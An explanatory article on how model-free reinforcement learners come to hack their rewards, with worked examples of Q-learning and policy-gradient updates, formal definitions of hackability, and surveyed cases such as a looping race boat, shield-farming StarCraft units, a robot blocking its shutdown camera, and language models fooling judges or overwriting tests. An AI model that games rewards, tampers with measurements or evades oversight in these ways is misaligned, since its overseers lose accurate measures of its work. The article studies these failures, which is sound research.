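# Reward hacking by reinforcement learners without world models

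## What is a model-free learner, and what is reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models. In model-free reinforcement learning, the program has no world model, meaning nothing that lets it predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Reward hacking occurs when a reinforcement learner, model-free or not, collects a lot of reward without doing what its designers wanted. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that circles to pick up the same bonuses and never finishes the race.

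### The learning loop

At each step, the learner is in some state, such as a position on a game board or a set of sensor readings. It picks an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. The usual formal description of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

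The learner's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The policy can be a table in a small problem, but in a large one it is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action or a probability for each action.

A learner that always went for the biggest immediate reward would play most games badly, because good moves often pay off late. The algorithms therefore aim at the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counted for less:

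G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 if it comes one step later and about 7.3 if three steps later. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The learner receives the reward only as a number, and nothing in the training loop distinguishes a reward for good work from one caused by an oversight in the code that computes it.

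### What the algorithms do with a reward

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sorts model-free methods into two families. Value-based methods estimate the return each action will bring and derive the policy from those estimates. Policy optimisation methods represent the policy as a function with adjustable parameters and tune those parameters directly.

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, belongs to the value-based family. It keeps a Q-value for every pair of state and action: its current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects one of these numbers:

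Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′,·) is the highest Q-value among the actions available there. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,·) is a new estimate of the return that takes the latest step into account. The bracket contains the prediction error, which is the new estimate minus the old one. The Q-value rises if the step went better than the old estimate implied and falls if it went worse, and the learning rate α sets how far it moves.

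In a simple corridor, two steps forward lead to an exit worth 10 points. All Q-values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first trip, the second step earns the 10 points, and its Q-value rises from 0 to 5. The first step's value stays at 0 because it earned nothing and led to a state whose Q-values were still 0. On the second trip, the first step leads to a state that now has a Q-value of 5, so its own value rises to 2.25, although that step has never earned any points. Over many trips, the first step's value approaches 9 and the second's approaches 10. Credit for a reward spreads backwards along the path that led to it, one step per visit.

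A Q-learner usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes it explores by trying another action, often at random. Without exploration, it would never revise its estimates of the actions it has stopped taking.

Policy-gradient methods, the best-known kind of policy optimisation, make no detour through a table of values. In REINFORCE, an early method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, the learner plays for a while, adds up the return, and then changes the parameters θ of its policy π as follows:

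θ ← θ + αG ∇log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more probable in that state. The return G scales the update, so actions followed by a high return become more likely by a larger amount than actions followed by a low one. Implementations usually subtract a baseline from G, such as the average return so far, so that actions that did worse than average become less likely. Suppose there is only one state, with two actions at 50 per cent each and an average reward of 3. The learner tries the first action and gets 4. In the simplest version of the method, with a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of that action rises to about 52.5 per cent. A training run consists of a very large number of these small updates.

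Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a later and widely used relative of REINFORCE, limits how far each update can change the policy, because large changes tend to ruin what the learner has already learned. It usually trains a second network that estimates values and supplies the baseline. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) groups REINFORCE and PPO under policy gradients and actor-critic methods (the "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is the value estimate) and covers model-based learning separately.

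Although these methods differ, they use a reward in much the same way. The reward strengthens the behaviour that preceded it, and none of the methods stores the reason for the reward.

### Learning with and without a model

A model-based learner, by contrast, has a model of its environment, either learned from experience or given to it. It chooses an action by simulating possible courses of action in the model and comparing the results.

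Two robots have learned a T-shaped maze with ten pellets of food in the left arm and two in the right. Both turn left. Then someone moves the ten pellets to the right arm and tells the robots. The model-based robot changes an entry in its model, recomputes, and turns right on its next trip. The model-free robot cannot use this information, because only its own experience can change its Q-values, which are 10 for left and 2 for right. It goes left, finds nothing, and the value of left drops to 9 (at a learning rate of 0.1), then to 8.1, and so on. If it always takes the action with the higher Q-value, it will make sixteen empty trips before it tries the right arm. Some random exploration would shorten the wait, but the robot would still have to visit the right arm to learn that there is more food there.

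Drummond and Niv (2020) make the same point in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* with the example of a blocked road on the way home, and they explain why the learner can't quickly correct its Q-values. A Q-value is a single sum of the rewards expected to follow an action. When one part of that future changes, the learner can't replace just that part of the sum because it never stored the parts separately.

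Animals seem to have both systems. In the experiments that Drummond and Niv review, rats first learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then made the food unattractive, for instance by giving the rats an injection that made them ill after they ate it. They offered the lever again without any food, so the rats could learn nothing new from pressing it. Rats with moderate training pressed much less, but rats with long training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Theorists read the first pattern as a sign of model-based choice and the second as a sign of model-free habit. This mapping from algorithm to brain is an interpretation, but the lever-pressing illustrates how a stored value persists after the reasons for it are gone.

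A model-based learner has to search through its model, which takes computation, and the errors of an imperfect model add up as the search goes further ahead. A model-free learner can look up the highest Q-value with very little computation, but it needs a great deal of trial and error before its Q-values are useful.

A model-free learner can still make predictions. A Q-value, for example, predicts how much return will follow, but it contains no information about what the next state will look like or which event will produce the reward. One commenter on the forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reasonably says that a learned value function is strictly speaking a model, "just a very crude one". The label "model-free" also describes only the training algorithm, and a large neural network trained this way may come to contain something like a world model.

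### Proxy reward and true reward

Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, as a number, at every step, so they choose something they can measure. They train the learner on this proxy reward, while the true reward is the measure of what they wanted. For a chess program, the true reward might be winning. A designer who thinks wins are too rare to learn from might instead reward the program for each piece it captures. Captures and wins usually go together, but a program that learns from captures alone may end up taking pieces and losing games.

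Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) for the return that a policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

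J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if a learner could switch from some policy π to another policy π′ and raise its proxy reward while lowering its true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is truly worth 1, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is safe, because whenever one choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy, its true value is at least as high. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2). Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy gives 1 for each, it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (proxy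 2, true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen (proxy 1, true value 3). If the kitchen were worth 2, the same proxy would be safe.

Safe proxies of this kind almost disappear once policies can be stochastic. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies the same. For instance, the proxy that was safe in the robot example becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. The theorem also covers policies that are almost deterministic but leave some room for random actions, so it applies to a Q-learner that explores. Useful unhackable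 proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones in a finite environment, but this is little help when training a network with REINFORCE or PPO, where the policy is stochastic by construction.

This is less worrying for a designer than it first appears, because hackability is, in the words of Skalse and colleagues, "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition requires only that a bad switch exist somewhere among the policies, and they call it arguably too strict. It counts a proxy for dishwashing as hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change, although no dishwashing robot will find that policy in training.

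*Correlated Proxies* (2024) finds the 2022 condition too restrictive. It argues that a definition should specify how low the true reward must fall and should apply only to proxies someone might reasonably have chosen, because a learner that scores badly after training on the exact negative of the true reward has not hacked its reward. Its own definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates in full, compares the learner with a reference policy, such as the one from which training began. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what engineers mean by reward hacking, which is that training made the system worse. However, the definition considers only the policy that maximizes the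 proxy, and model-free learners often settle on one that scores lower on it. Neither definition predicts what a particular training run will produce.

### Hacking, farming and tampering

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the term "reward hacking" to AI safety, listing it among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper used the term for cases in which the designer's written objective has an easy solution that satisfies it literally but defeats its purpose. Other researchers call much the same thing "specification gaming" or "reward gaming". Usage is loose enough that the 2022 paper on hackability appears in its conference proceedings as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, with "reward hacking" still in the abstract.

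Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problem with an office-cleaning robot, and two of their examples show different kinds of reward hacking. If the robot earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, it may make new messes to clean. This is reward farming, which means collecting the same reward over and over. The reward function works as written, but it rewards the wrong thing. If the robot instead earns its reward for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. This is reward tampering, which means changing the reward signal or the readings from which the reward function computes it. The office is as dirty as before, but the readings no longer reflect that. The chess program that wins pieces but loses games does neither, so reward hacking also includes behavior other than farming and tampering.

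Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, further divide tampering by whether the agent interferes with the reward function itself or with the information that function receives about the world. They distinguish both kinds from gaming a reward function that the agent leaves intact. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also separates gaming from tampering but counts both as reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues likewise treat tampering as a special case of hacking, and add that the distinction is somewhat blurred, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering whenever its effects show up in the state. The distinction is still useful because gaming requires only a badly chosen reward, whereas tampering requires a physical or digital route from the learner's actions to the measurement system,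 which many training environments lack.

Of these terms, "wireheading" has the least consistent meaning. It goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and the rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate themselves. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* recommends the narrowest current sense, which is direct interference with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues apply the word to tampering with the reward function's code or output. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, use it for any corruption of the agent's own internals for the sake of reward, including its observations and beliefs, but they class the circling boat as specification gaming. Some writers also use it for reward hacking in general. To interpret a claim that model-free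 learners do or do not "wirehead", a reader therefore needs to know which sense the writer is using.

### Why the shortcuts are puzzling

A model-free learner cannot exploit a loophole the way a person usually exploits one in a tax code, by reading the rules, noticing the gap, and working out what would follow from using it. A Q-table contains one number for each state-action pair, and a policy network trained with REINFORCE contains parameters that make some actions more probable than others. Neither algorithm has a variable for what the designers intended, so neither can detect when the reward differs from that intention. The algorithms also don't predict where an untried sequence of actions would lead.

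Amodei and colleagues point out that an exploit is, for the agent, "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". This explains why a learner would treat a reward from a loophole like any other, but not how it gets the first such reward. Everitt and colleagues, writing about tampering, do not assume that an agent must reason about causes to exploit its reward process, and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". If that is right, some process must turn blind trials and small numerical corrections into behaviour that looks as if someone had studied the rules for their weak points.

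## How does a learner without foresight find a shortcut?

A model-free learner finds a shortcut in three steps, none of which requires foresight. The learner happens to reach a reward while exploring randomly, the update credits the actions that came just before the reward, and those actions become more frequent, which brings more of the same experience.

### The first reward comes by chance

In a small hypothetical racing game, the learner has 4 possible actions at every step, and the designer wants it to finish the race. Two routes lead from the start. The road to the finish line takes 10 exact moves, gives 10 points and ends the run. A loop takes 4 exact moves, gives 1 point and leads back to the start, where another lap can begin. A wrong move on either route also puts the learner back at the start, with no points.

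Before training, all Q-values are zero, so the learner picks its actions at random. Completing the loop takes four right picks in a row, which happens once in 4⁴ = 256 tries. Finishing the race takes ten, which happens once in 4¹⁰, or about a million, tries. A random player therefore completes about 4,096 laps for every race it finishes. The reward for finishing is ten times as large, but its size has no effect on learning until the learner has received it.

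These odds worsen exponentially with the number of exact moves required. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) shows this with a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. The learner starts at one end of a row of N positions. At each position, one action moves it a step forward and the other drops it off the cliff and returns it to the start. Only the far end gives a reward. Random play needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to get there, which is about a million for 20 positions and a trillion for 40.

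Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that researchers use to test exploration, has the same structure. The first reward is a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what a player must do to get it: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump to avoid an enemy and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen estimate that uniformly random actions produce a reward about once in half a million steps. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gives a similar estimate for the key and adds that a random player leaves the first room only once every few million steps.

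### Credit moves backwards, one move per lap

Suppose the learner has just completed its first lap, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99. As in the corridor example, only the last move gains at first, and its Q-value rises from 0 to 0.5. On the second lap it goes up to 0.75, and the third move's value rises to 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.2475. The next laps continue the pattern:

| After lap | First move | Second move | Third move | Fourth move |
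|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.495 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.061 | 0.306 | 0.681 | 0.968 |
| 5 | 0.182 | 0.490 | 0.819 | 1.074 |

On the fourth lap, credit reaches the first move of the loop. Because the fourth move leads back to the start, it now gains credit for the next lap on top of its own point. The fourth move's Q-value passes 1 on the fifth lap, although no single move on the loop earns more than 1 point.

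Each new value also makes the next lap easier. If a learner always picks the action with the highest Q-value and breaks ties at random, then after the first lap it gets the fourth move right whenever it reaches that position. It has to guess only the other three moves, so its odds of completing a lap improve from one in 256 to one in 64. They improve to one in 16 after the second lap and one in 4 after the third, and after the fourth lap it no longer has to guess. Learning the loop therefore takes 256 + 64 + 16 + 4 = 340 tries on average, three quarters of which are needed to find the first reward. On a track without the loop, the same learner would need about 1.4 million tries to learn the route to the finish.

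Other model-free algorithms distribute credit faster. Some variants of Q-learning add up several steps of reward before each update, which credits several moves at once. REINFORCE credits every action in the try. In a simple version, with separate parameters for each position, a learning rate of 0.5 and a return of 1 for the lap, one lap raises the probability of each of the four moves from 25 to about 35 per cent. The chance of another lap rises from one in 256 to about one in 63, and a second lap raises it to about one in 23. Tries that earn nothing leave the policy unchanged, because the update is multiplied by a return of zero. Faster credit speeds up learning after the first reward, but the learner still has to find that reward first.

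### Repetition supplies the data

A reinforcement learner generates its own training data, so when its behaviour changes, so does the data it learns from next. At first, one try in 256 contains a lap. After a few laps, nearly every try does, and the learner gets hardly any experience of the road to the finish. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* reports a mild case of this in Montezuma's Revenge. One room had a reward in a dead end, and after collecting it once, the agent kept getting stuck in the area for a few episodes.

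A large neural network may learn nothing lasting from a single chance reward. The deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames of training, although random play of that length would have reached the key, the game's first reward, many times. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* therefore argues that the failure of early deep learners on the game is "not necessarily a failure of exploration". Presumably a few rewards among millions of unrewarded steps are not enough for the network to learn the behavior that earned them.

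Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how many rewards it takes. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Some such judges accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. The training used GRPO, a model-free relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A language model starts with habits from earlier training rather than with random moves like the racing learner, and its rare odd answers take the place of random exploration.

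Lyu and colleagues define the exposure of a pattern of junk answer as how often the model produced it before the training run, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. A pattern that makes up 2 per cent of the 256 answers in a training step, and that the judge accepts half the time, collects about 2.6 rewards per step. Of 36 main runs, 12 ended in exploitation, and in all 12 the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure, meaning the one rewarded most often at the start. The pattern the judge accepted most readily came first in only 6 of them. The patterns that took off had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before they spread noticeably, and the time this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

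Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model fell into any of the 14 junk patterns, and control runs from that starting point showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers therefore had to plant the patterns in the model's earlier training data. This makes the study weaker evidence of how often such hacking happens unaided, but it supports the account of the mechanism, in which the judge's blind spots existed from the start and the model did not exploit them as long as it almost never produced the answers that would have earned a reward.

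### The best-paid behaviour, or only the first one found

An observer who sees the racing learner go round and round cannot tell whether the loop is the best policy under the reward or merely the first one the learner found. The returns settle the matter. The first point on the loop comes with the fourth move, and another follows every four moves, so the loop is worth

γ³ + γ⁷ + γ¹¹ + … = γ³ / (1 − γ⁴),

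and the finish is worth 10γ⁹.

| Discount factor | Loop for ever | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 9.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop earns the highest discounted return. A learner that explored every route would still settle on it, and one that began by finishing races would eventually switch to it. Better exploration would only help the learner find the loop sooner. The combination of reward function and discount factor causes the problem, so the designer has to change one of them.

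At 0.9 the finish is worth nearly twice as much as the loop, and the learner keeps circling only because it found the loop first, so better exploration would help. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning with a table converges on the best policy in a finite problem, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. If random play finds a route only once in a million tries, a learner that gets a hundred thousand tries will probably miss it.

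Finishing is the better plan only when the discount factor is between about 0.72 and 0.97. Above that range, the endless series of laps is worth more. Below it, the learner discounts so steeply that one point after four moves is worth more than ten points after ten moves.

The distinction affects what counts as reward hacking. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* applies only to the policy that maximizes the proxy reward, so it can cover the loop at a discount factor of 0.99 but not at 0.9, although the two learners behave identically. To find out which case applies, a designer can drive the intended route by hand or with a script and compare its discounted score with the learner's.

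Both cases occurred in experiments by Lyu and colleagues. In four runs, they planted two junk patterns, one that the model initially produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The first pattern dominated early in all four runs. In three of them, the second overtook it 10 to 130 steps later and had replaced it by step 300. Once most answers in a group use the same trick, the group's average rises to that trick's acceptance rate, so only something the judge accepts even more often still scores above average. In the fourth run, the second pattern disappeared from the model's answers before this could happen, and the model stayed with the first. Continued training can thus correct a learner that settled too early, but in these runs it replaced one loophole with another that the judge accepted more often.

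### The robot that blocks the camera

The loop neither requires cunning nor appears to. *A toy model of the control problem* (Stuart Armstrong, 2015) describes a case where the shortcut looks like deception. A robot pushes six blocks around a small grid with a hole in the bottom right corner. Its designers want one block in the hole. A camera looks along the bottom row, and a simple program switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block in the hole. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each block in the hole and a tiny penalty for each step.

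The flaw is that the reward system registers each block with a probability of only 0.99. One block is therefore worth 0.99 on average, two are worth 0.9999, and six are worth almost exactly 1. The robot gains from pushing in extra blocks, but it can do so only if the camera doesn't end the run after the first. The best plan is to park a block in front of the camera, push other blocks into the hole behind it, and push the last one in at the end.

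A planning robot would need a model of the camera and the program behind it to find this behaviour, but a Q-learner, Armstrong writes, can learn it by trial and error "without knowing anything about" that program. A state is an arrangement of the robot and the blocks, so the table has separate entries for pushing a block into the hole when the bottom row is clear and when another block is in that row. The push ends the run if the row is clear, but if a block is in the way, the run continues and the update adds the discounted value of the next position. If later pushes earn more reward, the entry for the blocked row ends up higher. Credit then moves back from that push to the earlier move that put a block in the row, just as it moved back around the loop. The table has no entry for the camera, whose effect appears only as the difference between the values of the two pushes.

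Gwern Branwen's *DQN agent in toy control problem* describes a working version that runs in a web browser on a 5 by 7 grid. It changes Armstrong's rules so that each block earns a separate reward, with a probability of 0.8, because learning was very slow at 0.99. Branwen used a DQN after finding a table "a bit infeasible", and estimated that there were 3³⁵ possible boards, or about 5 × 10¹⁶. This is far too high, because the board always holds one robot and at most six blocks, which allows fewer than 60 million arrangements. A browser demonstration still could not visit most of these arrangements often enough to fill in a table.

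According to Branwen, the network seemed to learn to push a block into the hole within 3,000 actions, and by 30,000 it seemed to push a block into the bottom row first, but "it's hard to tell what the DQN is thinking". Branwen is more definite in a later essay, *AI Risk Demos*, writing that one can watch the agent learn the camera-blocking strategy after "perhaps 100,000 trials". Neither account counts blocks per run or compares repeated runs. A block in the bottom row is also weak evidence of camera blocking by itself, since a block can pass along that row on its way to the hole.

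Another reason to doubt the demonstration is that a commenter on a later post by Armstrong tried to make it behave deceptively and found that, under its rules, the best policy was to do what the designers wanted. The layout of the board supports this. One block starts directly below the robot in the same column as the hole, so three moves down push it in, and then the board resets. This earns an average of 0.8 points every three moves. An efficient version of the camera trick takes eleven moves to sink two blocks, and in that time pushing blocks straight down sinks three. Blocking the camera is the better policy only if the learner's estimates stop at the reset, so that a second block in the same run counts as a gain. The demonstration therefore shows a network learning to push a block into a hole, and possibly beginning to learn something more, but it is not good evidence that a model-free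 learner has discovered the camera trick.

That later post, Armstrong's *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version* (2017), shows at least that a table of Q-values can hold the strategy. For a simplified board, Armstrong computed every Q-value directly from the rules of the game. This is planning rather than trial and error, but each round of the calculation moves credit back by one move, so the number of rounds shows how far back credit must move before a strategy appears. After three rounds, the best plan in the table is for the robot to crash itself quickly, which stops the step penalty. After six, the best plan is to push one box into the hole. The plan of blocking the camera and pushing two boxes into the hole first appears after seventeen rounds, and the most efficient plan, which uses all the boxes, appears after twenty.

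With four actions to choose from, a learner moving at random would produce a particular sequence of 17 moves about once in 17 billion tries, and a particular sequence of six moves once in 4,096. The real odds are better, because many different sequences achieve the same thing and the learner doesn't have to find the whole trick at once. By the time it first leaves a block in the camera's view by accident, it already has a habit of pushing blocks into the hole. It only has to keep doing this to collect a reward that would not otherwise have been available. *AI Risk Demos* describes a similar sequence of events for a variant in which the robot can squash its overseer in a corner. Random moves take the robot into the corner, and further random moves sink several blocks. The value of going to the corner then rises slightly, so the robot goes there a little sooner the next time.

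One reader of Armstrong's original post objected that somebody would notice the robot misbehaving long before it had mastered all six blocks. This is a fair point about model-free learners, which can reach the exploit only through a long series of clumsy, partial attempts that an observer could see. Branwen largely concedes it but argues that a planner is the greater worry, because it could find the same strategy in its model without ever having tried it. The objection holds only if someone is watching and can tell a half-finished exploit from ordinary mistakes.

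### What puts a shortcut within reach

A short sequence of moves makes a shortcut easy to find, and rewards along the way have the same effect on a long one. If the designer of the racing game adds a point at the halfway mark, the learner faces two stretches of five moves, each of which random play completes once in 1,024 tries, in place of one stretch that it completes once in a million. This is why designers add intermediate rewards, and also how they create loops. If the learner can turn back and collect the halfway point again, it has a new source of income that is easier to find than the finish. (Potential-based shaping is a way of adding intermediate rewards without making such loops profitable.)

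Salimans and Chen shortened the search by starting the learner just before the end of a single recorded human playthrough of Montezuma's Revenge. Whenever the learner had mastered the remaining stretch, they moved the starting point further back. Search time then grows with the square of the number of moves instead of exponentially. Their agent scored 74,500 points, against 71,500 in the recording. It also took a different route by using a key that reappears after enough time has passed, which the researchers had not known would happen. This was harmless, but a method that helps a learner find the intended goal also helps it find unintended opportunities.

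Repeatability makes a shortcut valuable as well as easy to learn. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth 24.6 because it gives a point on every lap. If it gave the point only once, it would be worth 0.97, far less than the 9.1 for finishing. A repeatable reward also supplies the hundreds of reinforced examples that a network seems to need, unlike a one-off bonus in a distant corner.

A learner can find some shortcuts because they accompany good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge model a known bias, such as a bonus for certain words or for answers that praise themselves, and recorded when the model in training began to exploit it. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start early when the favoured feature was as common in good answers as in bad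 ones, and late when the feature was more common in bad answers. A likely reason is that ordinary training reinforces whatever accompanies success, so the feature spreads before the model exploits it for its own sake. The pattern comes from only six runs, so it is suggestive at best. No hacking appeared in two further settings, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the rarity of the behaviour.

A shortcut is also more likely to take over when the real task is hard. In the racing game, the learner almost never reaches the finish, so the loop has no competition. Lyu and colleagues found the same with their mathematics problems. Among runs that started from a model with planted patterns, junk answers took over in 12 of the 21 on hard problems. They took over in none of the runs on easy problems. On a hard problem, an accepted junk answer is often the only one in its group to receive any reward,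 so it is reinforced about 2.6 times as strongly as on an easy problem.

A learner that samples more finds more shortcuts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analysed 325 training runs in which language models could cheat on programming exercises, for instance by overwriting the tests. Sampling more attempts per exercise could make cheats reach half of all attempts sooner, as expected if cheating begins as a rare accident. Putting the easy exercises first also tended to bring this point forward, perhaps because the hard ones then come all together, when honest successes are scarce. The rate of cheating before training did not fully determine the timing. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the halfway point, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed. Exposure in the sense of Lyu and colleagues predicts which of several loopholes a model will exploit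 first, but it predicts less reliably when cheating will dominate under a different training schedule.

A learner without foresight still can't realistically find an exploit that takes a long, exact sequence of actions with no reward along the way. Human players studied how Super Mario World uses its memory and found series of inputs that make the game run arbitrary code, which would allow any score. A learner that presses buttons at random would have to hit on the whole series by accident, because the score doesn't reflect progress until the end. With four actions to choose from at each step, using ten times as much computing power for random search extends the sequence it can reach by fewer than two actions.

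## What shortcuts have such learners been seen to take?

Most of the evidence comes from researchers describing training runs that surprised them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such accounts from across machine learning. Some involve programs that were not model-free learners, and a few differ from the original reports. The model-free cases can be grouped fairly well by what the learner exploited: a reward it could collect repeatedly, a reward for novelty, a judge with a blind spot, or a fault in the environment.

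### Repeatable rewards

The circling boat comes from CoastRunners, a web game in which players score by hitting targets along a race course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned from this score. It found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. According to the post, this was more than anyone can score by completing the course in the normal way. Better exploration would therefore not have helped, because the agent had not missed a higher-scoring way to finish the race.

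Later accounts misstate some details. OpenAI ran CoastRunners on Universe, its own software for training agents on games, but Dharna and colleagues place it among the Atari games of the Arcade Learning Environment. The points for targets were the game's own score, which OpenAI's researchers had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing, but DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming describes them as intermediate rewards that someone had added to guide the learner. OpenAI's 2016 post calls the learner an "RL agent" and doesn't specify the algorithm. The starter agent that OpenAI released for Universe used A3C, a model-free actor-critic method, so the boat's learner was probably model-free too, though this is an inference.

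OpenAI suggested ways to fix the behavior but did not report a fix. An agent that imitated human players would head for the finish, because nearly all human players do. People could also rate the agent's episodes, and the post suggests that a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Dharna and colleagues point out that the track mattered as much as the reward. If the targets had been elsewhere, or the course had no lagoon, the agent probably would not have learned to circle under the same scoring rule.

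In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, using Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is far away, a lap with a radius of 50 metres takes the bicycle about 100 metres towards the goal, for which it is rewarded, and then 100 metres back without punishment. A penalty for retreat equal to the reward for approach would bring the total for a lap to zero. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle, so a learner that has only just stopped falling over can keep riding them.

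*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduces a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate learner controls each unit in one of the armies. The default reward counts the damage that army deals and the enemies it kills, and adds a bonus for winning. The paper tests four algorithms from the Q-learning family and one actor-critic method, none of which uses a world model.

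Damage to an enemy's shield counts towards the reward, and the units of one race, the Protoss, regain their shields when they haven't been hit for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that when the learners could have finished off a Protoss enemy, they instead let its shield recover and then attacked it again. For example, killing an enemy with 100 points of health and 50 points of shield outright yields 150 points of damage and the bonus for the kill, but each time the learners let the shield refill, they can gain another 50 points. They can repeat this until the time limit, when an unfinished battle counts as a defeat.

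Samvelyan gave no figure for how much reward the learners gained this way. Dharna and colleagues write that the team patched the exploit, and the published results are consistent with this. QMIX, the strongest of the five algorithms, won more than 95 per cent of its battles in a scenario with eight Protoss enemies, which it could not have done by sparing them. However, some chance to exploit the reward seems to remain. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight alternative to the benchmark, reports that the reward is scaled to keep the total from exceeding 20, but that it sometimes does because health and shields regenerate.

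The NetHack case is weaker evidence than it first appears. NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player must descend through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and climb back out. Winning is so rare that a learner rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so researchers usually train on changes in the game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to "camp" on the early levels and repeatedly kill monsters there.

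*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' report on the competition, gives a different account of who chose to camp. The top three places went to bots that people had programmed by hand. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) says the winner stayed on the first level until the character reached experience level 8 and then descended quickly, so in that case the programmers chose to camp. The best neural entry was a hybrid, in which a trained network did the fighting and hand-written rules explored the dungeon. Most of the other neural entries did use model-free policy-gradient methods, and one finalist among them also seems to have kept to the first level. But Hambro and colleagues call this kind of restriction "intentional" and blame the teams for favouring score over progress. The competition is good evidence that the score was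 a poor proxy for progress, but it does little to show that model-free learners discovered this by themselves.

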